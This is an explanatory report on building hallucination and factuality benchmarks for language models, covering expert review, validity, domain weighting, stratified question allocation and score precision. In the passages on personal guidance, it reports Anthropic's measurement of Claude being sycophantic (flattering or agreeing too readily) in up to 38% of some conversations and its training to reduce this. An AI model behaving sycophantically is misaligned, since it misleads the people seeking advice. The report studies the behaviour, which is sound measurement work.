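*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes what went wrong when the researchers brought in an expert late. They prepared 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions and answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources before a physician answered them. They treated the experts' answers as the truth, put the questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran both sets of answers through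 a program that produced 12 scores, including a total hallucination score.

On the voting questions, the model's total was worse than the practitioner's, at 11.0 against 9.2. On the medical questions, the program rated the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. It counted roughly three times as many factual claims in the physician's answers and found no references to evidence. When the researchers asked the physician what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". Doctors don't give references when they talk to patients, so the program penalized him for answering as doctors normally do, which is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's terms.

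Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must be involved from the beginning. Their case study fits that conclusion but doesn't test it, because they never compared early and late involvement in the same domain, and each domain had only one expert. The main fault was also in the scoring program, which would have misjudged the physician's style no matter who wrote the questions. But an expert who saw the scoring rules in advance might well have spotted the problem, which would have taken far less effort than discovering it at the end.

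Norman and colleagues acknowledge that doctors, lawyers and scientists often charge several hundred dollars an hour, and that a doctor's work on one domain is of little use in another. They reply that this cost is tiny compared with that of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same expert material until the underlying science or law changes. The argument about reuse is weaker for a factuality evaluation, because questions about recent changes expire quickly and even lasting questions can become too easy, as Artificial Analysis found within a year. A blueprint and a list of essential topics should last longer than the questions.

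### The limits of expert judgment

Messick objects to the traditional idea of content validity. In his view, experts can't establish a test's validity by agreeing that every question belongs in it, because validity concerns what the scores mean and the experts have looked only at the questions.

MedQA, for example, takes its questions from exams that medical educators have refined over decades. Alaa and colleagues matched each question to ten hospital cases in which doctors had arrived at the same diagnosis or drug, and tested seven models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the MedQA questions right but only 28% of the hospital cases. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero, so a hospital that picked the model with the better exam score would have done no better than picking at random.

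Even when GPT-4 had answered a MedQA question correctly, it got only 29% of the matching hospital cases right, almost the same as its overall rate. Part of the gap has little to do with medical knowledge, because MedQA is multiple choice and the hospital cases were not, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes. Alaa and colleagues also concede that two cases with the same diagnosis may not be clinically similar. Still, expert review of the exam questions would not have revealed the discrepancy.

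An evaluator can reply to Messick's objection that the evidence needed depends on the claim. AERA accepts that developers can show that a test represents a curriculum without showing that it predicts anything else. A claim about error rates is close to this kind of claim, because an evaluator who reports how often a model gives false answers to a defined range of questions is mostly counting the errors the claim is about. People who use MedQA to show that a model can practise medicine, by contrast, have to infer a complex ability from exam answers. A factuality evaluation can therefore rely more on content evidence than a test of clinical skill can, and Messick himself includes content as one of six aspects of validity.

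A claim that the test results extend to real use needs its own evidence. To check this, the evaluator could take a random sample of a few hundred real user questions, have experts grade the model's answers, and compare the error rates with those on the test for each cell of the blueprint. If the model gets 10% of the test's lasting health facts wrong but 25% of comparable user questions, the blueprint is missing something about real questions. For example, users may leave out details or ask about rarer conditions.

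### Publishing the gaps

No blueprint covers everything, so the evaluator should publish what it leaves out. AERA suggests marking the parts of the content area that have no questions. For the British assistant, these omissions would include questions in Welsh, disputed history, practical skills, and local information such as bus times.

The list is more useful if the evaluator also reports what share of real questions the blueprint misses. Suppose the evaluator takes 1,000 real factual questions and finds that 850 fit a cell of the blueprint and 150 fit none. If the model's error rate is 12% on the covered questions, weighted by how often people ask them, its error rate on all 1,000 must lie between 10.2% (if it gets none of the other 150 wrong) and 25.2% (if it gets all of them wrong). The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but readers can see from the range how much it depends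 on untested questions.

AERA also expects developers to report how they chose their experts, what qualifications the experts had, whether the experts worked independently and how far they agreed. A reader can then judge whether, for example, ten cardiologists were the right people to decide what belongs in a health test.

### How benchmark developers choose their questions

Developers of language-model benchmarks rarely take all these steps. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

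The reviewers also recorded how developers selected their questions. In 12.3% of cases, the developers used only convenience sampling, taking whatever data was readily available. Another 27.0% used it for part of the benchmark, for a total of about 39%, though a later passage in the paper gives the total as 27.0%. Just over 55% used targeted sampling at least in part, which means they defined the range of possible questions and deliberately chose some from it, much as an evaluator does with a blueprint. Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined range.

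These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, including tests of reasoning and programming, so the shares for factuality evaluations alone could differ. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Classifying the papers took a good deal of judgment, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

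Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that reuses them can't show how models cope with large numbers, which are harder for them. Factuality evaluators run a similar risk when they take their questions from Wikipedia, whose editors choose what to cover for their own reasons. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the range of questions into groups and samples from each. They add that a small set of well-chosen questions can support a claim better than a large set, and costs less to run.

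## Should domains be weighted by use, by economic value, by possible harm or equally?

The blueprint for the British assistant gives each domain 100 questions, but the domains don't have to count equally in the overall score. An evaluator can choose the weights separately, even after the models have answered. The evaluator first has to decide what readers want to know about a model, because the choice of weights depends on it.

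Suppose an evaluator tests two models in three domains and finds these error rates. All error rates and weights in this example are invented.

| Model (invented) | Health | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Y | 12% | 15% | 12% |

X is better by 7 percentage points in health and 2 in software, while Y is better by 15 points in law. X therefore has the lower overall error rate whenever

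7 × health weight + 2 × software weight > 15 × law weight

The next table applies five weighting rules to the same answers. Two of them favour X and three favour Y.

| Rule | Weights for health, law and software | What the score describes | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 60%, 10%, 30% | How often people get a false answer | 9% | 12.3% |
| Economic value | 40%, 20%, 40% | Errors in paid work, with each field counted by its wages | 12% | 12.6% |
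| Possible harm | 31.6%, 52.6%, 15.8% | The cost of the errors people receive | 18.9% | 13.6% |
| Equal | One third each | The average over the listed domains | 15% | 13% |
| Worst domain | Only the worst domain counts | The result for people who ask about the model's weakest subject | 30% | 15% |

### Use

Weights that match what people ask are the easiest to interpret. Of every 1,000 questions in the example, 600 concern health, 100 law and 300 software. X gets 90 of the 1,000 wrong and Y gets 123, so a company that wants to give its users as few false answers as possible should choose X.

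AI companies have published a lot of data on use since 2025, but they rarely break it down by subject, as an evaluator needs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations. These categories describe what people want from the model, and a request for guidance can concern any subject.

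A domain's share also depends on what researchers count. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies only 49% of messages as "asking". In the rest, people want the model to produce something or are expressing themselves. If nearly all the health messages are questions, health makes up about a tenth of what people ask, twice its share of messages.

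Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorts about 38,000 conversations by subject, all of them ones in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. But Anthropic left out requests for objective information, so these shares can't serve directly as weights in a factuality evaluation.

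Use also differs between products. Anthropic's March report on Claude's economic effects (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website and apps, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small part of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. An evaluator who weights by use therefore has to specify whose use and in which languages, since more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

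Even for one product, the shares are only estimates. Anthropic has a model sort conversations by answering a question about each one, and its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Researchers see only the totals, which protects users' privacy but makes such mistakes hard to catch.

Use also changes quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations, partly because of school holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

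If legal questions increased eightfold in the example, law would make up 47% of all questions. X's error rate would rise to 17.6% and Y's to 13.4%, so Y would be the better model for those few days. Averaging over a year removes these peaks but not longer trends, such as people asking more often for things a model has learned to do. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, for instance, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

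Users may also ask a model less about subjects it handles badly, which is a more serious problem for this rule. Suppose X's mistakes about law drive away half the people who ask legal questions. Law's share of questions falls from 10% to about 5%, and X's overall error rate improves from 9% to 7.9%, although its answers are no better. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison of new and experienced Claude users leaves out people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped using it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving every model the same weights and basing them partly on other sources.

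### Economic value

Wages have two advantages over usage data: governments publish them for whole economies, and an AI company can't change them by attracting or losing users. Weighting by wages also emphasizes fields where a more reliable model could save a lot of expensive work. AA-Omniscience uses wages to justify its list of domains, and an evaluator could also use them as weights. In the example, weighting by wages reduces X's lead to 0.6 percentage points.

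But wages leave out unpaid activities such as voting or looking after a parent. This is a large omission, since Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT use. OpenAI says some of the value of this use doesn't show up in measures like GDP.

Weighting domains by wages would give little importance to many of the questions for which people most need a model to know facts. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. By this measure, the average value of tasks on Claude's website and apps fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November 2025 and February 2026, mainly because programmers moved to another Anthropic product and people asked more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather.

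Pay is also a poor measure of how much harm a mistake does. In Anthropic's June report, tasks typical of marketing managers correspond to a wage of $80 an hour and those typical of pharmacists to $68. An evaluator who weighted questions by hourly pay would count a mistake about an advertising campaign more heavily than one about a drug interaction.

### Possible harm

The questions people ask most often aren't always the ones that matter most to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use, but that the scientists surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Someone can lose their home because of a wrong answer about an eviction deadline, even if people rarely ask about evictions.

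To take this into account, an evaluator can multiply each domain's share of questions by the average cost of an error there:

domain weight = (share of questions × cost of an error) / Σ (share of questions × cost of an error)

Suppose an error about law costs ten times as much as one about health or software. Health gets 60 × 1 = 60, law 10 × 10 = 100 and software 30 × 1 = 30. Dividing each by the total of 190 gives the weights in the table, which put Y ahead. The scores now measure the cost of errors instead of their rate, so X's 18.9% means that its errors cost 18.9% as much as they would if it got every question wrong.

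A Stanford University team in Anthropic's pilot programme for outside researchers found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of Claude conversations. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In its own study, Anthropic found that people asked about immigration, infant care, medicine doses and credit card debt. Some said they turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so they may have had nobody to correct a false answer.

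It is hard to decide how serious an error is and who should judge. Lawyers know the consequences of a missed deadline but may overrate the importance of their own field. Users know how a mistake affected them, but only if they discover it. A developer benefits when errors are rated as less serious in the domains where its model is weak.

A language model could supply the estimates at little expense. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use one to rate the facts that a long answer should include, giving each fact 1 to 5 points for relevance to the question and 1 to 5 for how central it is to the topic. They convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight, so that leaving out a central fact lowers the score more than leaving out a detail. An evaluator could collect ratings of harm in the same way, but would then have to convert them into amounts of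 harm, because an error rated 5 may do a thousand times as much harm as one rated 1. On Jafari and colleagues' scale, a fact with the lowest rating for both relevance and centrality has no weight.

A rough estimate of how serious errors are in each domain is often enough to choose between models. With the use shares in the example, Y is the better choice whenever a legal error is more than 3.2 times as serious as an error in the other domains. If experts' estimates of this ratio range from 4 to 50, they should all still prefer Y. If the estimates range from 2 to 5, the evaluator should report that the choice depends on how serious legal errors are, and that experts disagree about this.

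Assigning the same harm to every error in a domain also hides large differences between those errors. A wrong dose and a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin are both health errors. Suppose that a tenth of X's legal errors are serious, compared with half of Y's. X then makes serious errors on 3% of legal questions and Y on 7.5%, so X is safer on legal questions even though it makes more errors on them. Evaluators who want to measure harm should therefore rate individual errors, as the lawyers did when they compared answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

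### Equal weights

Equal weights require no usage data, wage statistics or estimates of harm. Anyone can reproduce them, and an evaluator can't adjust them afterwards to favour a particular model. They are a reasonable choice for a general-purpose benchmark whose readers have very different needs.

However, results under equal weighting depend on how the evaluator divides knowledge into domains. Suppose the evaluator splits health into "diseases" and "medicines", and each model has the same error rate in both halves as in health as a whole. Health now counts twice. X's average error rate falls from 15% to 12.5% and Y's from 13% to 12.75%, so X overtakes Y because of how the domains were divided.

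Benchmarks divide knowledge very differently. With equal weights, each domain would count for 17% of the score in AA-Omniscience, which has six domains, and 6% in OmniBench, which has 16. An evaluator who uses equal weights should therefore settle the list of domains before seeing any results, preferably by following an existing classification. It also helps to check whether the ranking stays the same under a different but equally sensible division.

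### The worst domain

X's weakness in law barely lowers its use-weighted score, because only one question in ten is about law. But a tenant who uses X only to ask about her lease gets a false answer 30% of the time, and X's accuracy in medicine doesn't help her. Judging each model by its worst domain protects people like her, who are too few to affect an average much.

The rule ignores every domain except the worst, though. X's error rate in health could rise from 5% to 30% without changing its score. The worst domain may also be one where mistakes do little harm, such as television trivia.

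Chance also has a large effect on the worst domain's result. If a model has a true error rate of 15% in every domain and is tested on 100 questions in each, its highest measured error rate will be about 20% on average with six domains and about 23% with 42. Evaluators who use this rule should therefore compare models only on the same set of domains and retest each model's worst domain with new questions.

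In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised people too readily. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships, even though spirituality had the highest rate, because relationships had the most sycophantic conversations in total, about a third of them by Anthropic's figures.

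### What developers have a reason to improve

A developer can improve its score most by reducing errors in the domains with the highest weights. Under the use weights, cutting X's error rate by 4 points improves its overall score by 2.4 points if the cut is in health, but by only 0.4 if it is in law. Under the harm weights, the same cut improves the score by 1.3 points in health and 2.1 in law. If only the worst domain counts, X can improve its score only by making fewer errors in law, until its error rate there falls to 10%, its rate in software.

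There is little evidence that developers respond to domain weights in this way. Jackson and colleagues argue that scoring rules influence training, but they discuss rewards for guessing, not the choice of domains. Anthropic's work on relationships is closer, since the company used the number of cases in a domain to decide where to direct its training. But that number was an internal count, not a published score.

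Anthropic trained new models on invented conversations about relationships, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across the other domains, so the focus on relationships doesn't seem to have made them worse. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

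Factual knowledge would probably spread less between domains than general habits such as avoiding flattery and abstaining when unsure. A model that learns either habit in one domain may apply it in others, but it doesn't learn tenancy law from extra training on medicine. A developer that concentrated on health because of its high weight could therefore make the model more cautious about law without teaching it more law.

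### Letting readers choose the weights

No single set of weights suits every reader, so evaluators should publish the results for each domain and let readers apply their own. A hospital whose staff ask about health 80% of the time and software 20% would get an error rate of 6% from model X and 12% from model Y. A law firm that asks about law 90% of the time and software 10% would get 28% from X and 14.7% from Y. If the evaluator published only the equally weighted averages, 15% for X and 13% for Y, the hospital would pick Y even though X makes fewer errors on its mix of questions.

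For each domain, readers need the numbers of correct, partially correct and wrong answers, the number of abstentions, and the total number of questions, which shows how precise the result is. Rankings or colours aren't enough, because readers can't average them. A simple spreadsheet or a page with adjustable weights would do the arithmetic. Readers who don't know their own mix of questions can start from public data. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers OpenAI's usage figures free for anyone to reuse with attribution, although readers would still have to match OpenAI's categories to the test's domains.

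Many people will quote only one number, however many the evaluator publishes. The evaluator should therefore include the weighting rule in the headline score, as in "9% wrong, weighted by use", and say whether another reasonable rule would change the ranking.

Results by domain also let readers use different models for different domains. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model for the task rather than for its general performance. With the use weights in the example, someone who sent legal questions to Y and everything else to X would get a false answer 7.5% of the time, less often than with either model alone.

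## How should a fixed number of questions be divided among domains?

An evaluator who has chosen the domains and their weights still has to decide how many questions to ask in each domain. A domain with a weight of 15% can have a third of the questions, as long as its error rate still counts for 15% of the overall score.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they estimate a national unemployment rate and want enough people from every region. They use stratified sampling, in which they draw a random sample from each group, or stratum, and weight each group's result by its share of the population. In a factuality evaluation, the domains are the strata and the domain weights replace the population shares.

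Suppose an evaluator can ask 1,000 questions across three domains. Entertainment has a weight of 60%, health 25% and law 15%, and the model's true error rates are 5%, 20% and 50% (all invented numbers). The true overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.15 × 50%, or 15.5%.

### Three ways to divide the questions

A measured error rate depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error describes how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one. For a domain with error rate p and n questions, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and the measured rate falls within that distance of the true rate in about 95% of tests.

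The overall standard error combines the domains:

overall standard error = √ Σ (domain weight² × p(1 − p) / n)

Proportional allocation gives each domain a share of the questions equal to its weight, while equal allocation gives every domain the same number. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the overall standard error is smallest when each domain's number of questions is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard deviation of a single result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's error rate in that domain. It is largest, at 0.5, when the model gets half the questions wrong, and falls to 0.22 at an error rate of 5%.

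In the example, weight times standard deviation is 0.131 for entertainment, 0.100 for health and 0.075 for law. These add up to 0.306, so entertainment gets 0.131 / 0.306, or 43% of the questions.

| Allocation | Entertainment | Health | Law | Overall standard error | Standard error in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 600 | 250 | 150 | 1.03 points | 4.1 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.99 points | 2.7 points |
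| Neyman | 428 | 327 | 245 | 0.97 points | 3.2 points |

The choice of allocation hardly affects the overall result, but it matters a lot for law, where the margin of error is ±8 points under proportional allocation and ±5.4 under equal allocation.

Even drawing 1,000 questions at random from the whole mix, without regard to domain, would make the overall figure only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.14 points. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates two textbook results behind these numbers. Proportional allocation gives a smaller standard error than a simple random sample, and Neyman's allocation improves on proportional allocation most when the standard deviations differ most between groups. Here they differ only by a factor of about two, so Neyman's allocation would reduce the standard error only a little further.

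Neyman's allocation also depends on the model being tested, which is a problem for a benchmark used on many models, but the dependence is weak. If a newer model cut the error rates to 2%, 5% and 10%, the best allocation would be 458, 297 and 245, which is close to the one in the table. Results from last year's models are therefore good enough for planning.

Questions may also cost more in some domains. The rule for this case, given in *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026), is to divide each domain's share by the square root of the cost of one question. If a law question costs four times as much as the others because a lawyer has to write it, the rule halves law's share relative to the other domains.

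Equal allocation also helps when readers apply their own weights. Suppose a law firm weights law at 80% and the other two domains at 10% each. The standard error of its overall score is 3.3 points with the proportional test and 2.2 with the equal one.

But equal allocation can work badly when the weights are very uneven. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the confidence the model had stated. Of these answers, 80.5% were correct. They then simulated checking only 200 answers, 5,000 times for each allocation. The accuracy estimates were typically off by 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman's. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so equal allocation used too many checks on small groups that barely affect the total. It was worse than not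 using groups at all, since a simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points. An evaluator with one dominant domain and several tiny ones would have the same problem.

### How many questions a single domain needs

To report a domain's error rate with a chosen margin of error, an evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

A margin of 5 points requires 323 questions in a domain with an error rate of 30%, and 385 at an error rate of 50%. At an error rate of 5% it requires only 73, but a margin as large as the error rate is of little use. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. An evaluator who has too few questions in a domain can use results from other domains to help estimate its error rate, but this may hide an unusual weakness.

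In the example, the evaluator can meet this standard in every domain with almost no loss of precision in the overall result. Law gets the 385 questions it needs, and Neyman's rule divides the other 615 between entertainment (348) and health (267). All three domains then have a margin of 5 points or less, and the overall standard error is 1.01 points, still slightly lower than under proportional allocation.

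A test with many topics can't measure each one precisely unless it is very large. The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, an average of 143 per topic. At an error rate of 30%, the margin of error for an average topic is 7.5 points, so a measured 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 38%. Reporting all 42 topics to within 5 points would take more than 13,500 questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, or about 71 per topic, which widens the margin to nearly 11 points. Its six domains average 500 questions each, which gives a margin of about 4 points per domain.

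Net scores are less precise than error rates, because replacing a correct answer with a wrong one changes the total by two points instead of one. With Claude Fable 5.1's overall results (68% correct, 22% wrong), the margin of error for the net score is about 7 points in a domain with 500 questions and 19 points in a topic with 71. Artificial Analysis publishes a coloured map of net scores for individual programming languages, each covering only part of the software questions, so a small difference in colour between two models could easily be due to chance.

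Comparisons between two models are more precise than these margins suggest if both answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 30% of a topic's 143 questions wrong and another gets 22% wrong. If each had answered its own set of questions, the 8-point difference would have a margin of 10 points. But if they answered the same set, questions that are hard for both don't affect the difference. If the first model alone is wrong on 14% of the questions and the second alone on 6%, the margin is about 7 points, and the difference is probably real.

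### What a public tenth can show

Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train models on them. They matched the full test's mix of domains and topics, and chose the public questions so that models' results would be close to those on the full set. They consider the public questions enough to indicate a model's overall performance, but warn that results by domain or topic "should not be considered reliable".

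The sample sizes explain the warning. At an error rate of 30%, 600 questions give an overall margin of 3.7 points. Each domain averages 100 public questions, which gives a margin of 9 points, and each topic averages about 14, which gives a margin of 24 points. A developer could therefore learn very little from the public set about whether a model is weak in one topic.

The two sets agree closely partly because Jackson and colleagues selected the public questions to reproduce the full results. Comparing the sets on models released after that selection would be a fairer check.

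The near-perfect correlation between public and private net scores on version 1.1 partly reflects how much the models differ overall. If their net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave a typical gap of about 3 points between a model's score on one set and the score predicted from the other. Gaps of that size are compatible with the average difference of 0.2 points because positive and negative gaps cancel. The comparison also covers only overall scores, so it doesn't show that the public questions are reliable for a single domain.

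### Questions that measure nearly the same thing

The calculations so far assume that each question provides new information. SimpleQA's 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities don't meet this assumption, because a model will get many of them right if it has learned a good list of founding dates and most of them wrong if it hasn't.

Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure how alike its results are with a correlation, which is 0 if two questions in the cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if a model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The number of independent questions that would provide as much information is

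effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

where m is the number of questions in the cluster. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the 119 questions are worth 119 / 36.4, or about three independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. The result depends on the assumed correlation, though. At 0.05, the cluster would be worth about 17 questions.

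Haas and colleagues also found eight questions about the codes of Indian regional transport offices and seven about which episode of *South Park* contains a particular event. At the same correlation of 0.3, the eight questions about codes are worth 2.6 independent ones. The 111 questions in the Colombian cluster beyond the first eight therefore add less than one independent question's worth of information about a model's overall knowledge.

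They can even make the overall score less precise. Suppose SimpleQA's other 4,207 questions are all independent. With the cluster included, the score is only as precise as one from about 2,190 independent questions, because a model's results on the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities tend to rise and fall together. If the evaluator deleted all but one of them, the score would be as precise as one from 4,208. The effect is modest in a test this large. At an error rate of 40%, the cluster widens the margin of error from 1.5 points to 2.1. A cluster of that size in a domain with 300 questions would reduce the precision of that domain's score much more.

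Writing several questions from one source saves time, but it can create clusters that evaluators don't notice. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 health questions, ten from each of 30 official web pages, and the correlation within a page is 0.1. Those questions provide as much information as 158 independent ones, and the margin at an error rate of 30% is about 7 points instead of 5. Writing two questions from each of 150 pages would provide the equivalent of 273 independent questions.

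### Random selection within a domain

Stratified sampling only works if the questions within each domain are selected at random. Choi and colleagues distinguish what the checked answers show alone from what random selection adds. Suppose an evaluator has a model's answers to 8,000 questions, checks 200 and finds 160 (80%) correct. If we don't know how the evaluator picked the 200, the model's accuracy on all 8,000 could be anywhere from 2% (if every unchecked answer is wrong) to 99.5% (if every one is right). If the evaluator picked them at random, the model's accuracy is probably within 5.5 points of 80%.

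When Haas and colleagues balanced SimpleQA's topics and answer types to make SimpleQA Verified, they kept the hardest questions rather than a random sample. Readers could still use the topic labels to apply their own weights, but no weighting would give the error rate for typical questions on those topics.

Random selection needs a list to select from. An evaluator with a large collection of real user questions can sort it by domain and draw the required number from each. Without one, they can use a list of sources, such as all the pages on a national health service's website, and draw 300 pages at random, then one fact at random from each. The question writer has to use that fact, even if it is dull, unless it fails a rule set in advance, such as having a single correct answer. Recording how many facts fail shows how much of the domain the test can't cover.

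This procedure gives a fact on a short page a better chance of selection than a fact on a long one. The evaluator can correct for this by making a page's chance of selection proportional to the number of facts on it. Even then, the sample represents what the website covers, which may differ from what people ask.

### Getting more from fewer questions

Neyman's allocation requires the standard deviation in each domain, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing the model. The evaluator can first ask a few questions in each domain, then use the results to decide how to divide the rest.

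A small first round can be misleading. If a model's true error rate in a domain is 5%, it has a 77% chance of getting the first five questions right. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a simple rule based on it will assign the domain no more questions.

Morikawa and colleagues tested a way around this. After the first round, their method chooses questions one at a time. Another question in a domain reduces the variance of the overall result by

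domain weight² × p(1 − p) / (n(n + 1))

With 600, 250 and 150 questions in the earlier example, one more law question reduces the variance about five times as much as one more entertainment question. Since p is unknown, the method randomly draws a plausible value for each domain's spread, using a wider range for domains that have had few questions. It then picks the domain where the reduction looks largest, so a domain that looked easy after five questions still gets chosen sometimes.

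In a simulation with five groups and error rates from 2% to 35%, the method's mean squared error was at most about 15% above that of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations. Equal allocation was 36% to 49% above the ideal, and the two simple adaptive rules had mean squared errors 4 to 79 times the ideal. Results were similar when Morikawa and colleagues estimated how often a program misclassified online comments. Of 2,000 checks, the ideal allocation assigned 703 to the group where the program was least confident, the new method assigned 695, and one of the simple rules assigned 1,506. Without such a method, an evaluator is therefore safer dividing questions equally than using a simple rule based on a handful of results.

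In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the first round by having a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times. They sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varies, then check more of the larger model's answers in groups where the small model was inconsistent. Because they still choose questions at random within each group, the estimate is less precise but not biased if the small model's consistency is a poor predictor of where more checking is needed.

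In four comparisons, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer checked answers (22.9% on average) than a simple random sample of the same precision. On a corrected version of MMLU, for example, 144 checks gave the same precision as a simple random sample of 200. In another experiment on that test, the method reduced the mean squared error by 16% on average, while equal and proportional allocation reduced it by about 9%. The ideal allocation reduced it by 17%, so better allocation between these groups could have lowered the error only slightly more.

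Choi and colleagues also examined whether a second model could replace most of the human checks. The second model judges every answer without seeing the correct one, and people check a sample of its verdicts to correct for its mistakes. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of 56 model pairings on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human checks than checking a random sample of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human checks. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate overall and still miss many of the wrong ones.

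These methods reduce the number of answers that need checking, but the experiments only simulated that saving, using tests whose answers were already known. In a factuality evaluation with short answers, most of the work is writing the questions and verifying the reference answers, and asking a model all of them then takes little extra effort. The savings would matter more to an evaluator who has thousands of real user questions and must pay doctors or lawyers to judge each reply. The groups in both the comments experiment and Liu and colleagues' work also reflect how uncertain a model is, which separates likely errors from likely correct answers better than most domains do. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by dividing the questions in each domain according to whether a small model answers them consistently.

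Morikawa and colleagues warn that a method designed to make one average precise may assign very few questions to groups with low weights or little variation, even if those groups matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting a minimum number of questions for each group in advance. With a minimum of 385 law questions, for example, an adaptive method could distribute the other 615 in any way, and the evaluator could still report the error rate in law to within 5 percentage points.

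## How many domains are enough?

An evaluator with 1,000 questions can ask 200 in each of five domains or 20 in each of fifty. If readers care only about those five domains, questions in the other 45 are wasted. But if the five stand for a larger body of knowledge, spreading the questions over fifty domains can compare models more reliably than asking ten times as many questions in the original five.

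### Where differences in scores come from

Generalizability theory is a method from educational measurement for deciding how to spread a test over different conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates it with invented results for five soldiers who perform a revolver test on two occasions at two stations, with four observers scoring them. A soldier's score may depend on the day, station and observer as well as on skill. Analysts use the theory to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more days, stations or observers.

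In a factuality evaluation, models take the place of soldiers. The table lists the sources of variance, with invented figures in squared percentage points.

| Source | Meaning | Role in comparing models | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models make fewer mistakes overall | The difference the evaluator wants to measure | 100 |
| Domain | Some domains are harder for every model | None, if all models answer the same questions | – |
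| Question | Some questions in a domain are harder for every model | None, for the same reason | – |
| Model-by-domain interaction | A model is unusually strong or weak in a domain | Error, if the domains are a sample | 36 |
| Model and question together | A model happens to know or not know a particular fact | Error | 2,000 |

The last figure is large because a model's result on one question is either 0% or 100% wrong. Averaging over questions and domains reduces both kinds of error:

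error variance = interaction variance / number of domains + question-level variance / total number of questions

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between models:

coefficient = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

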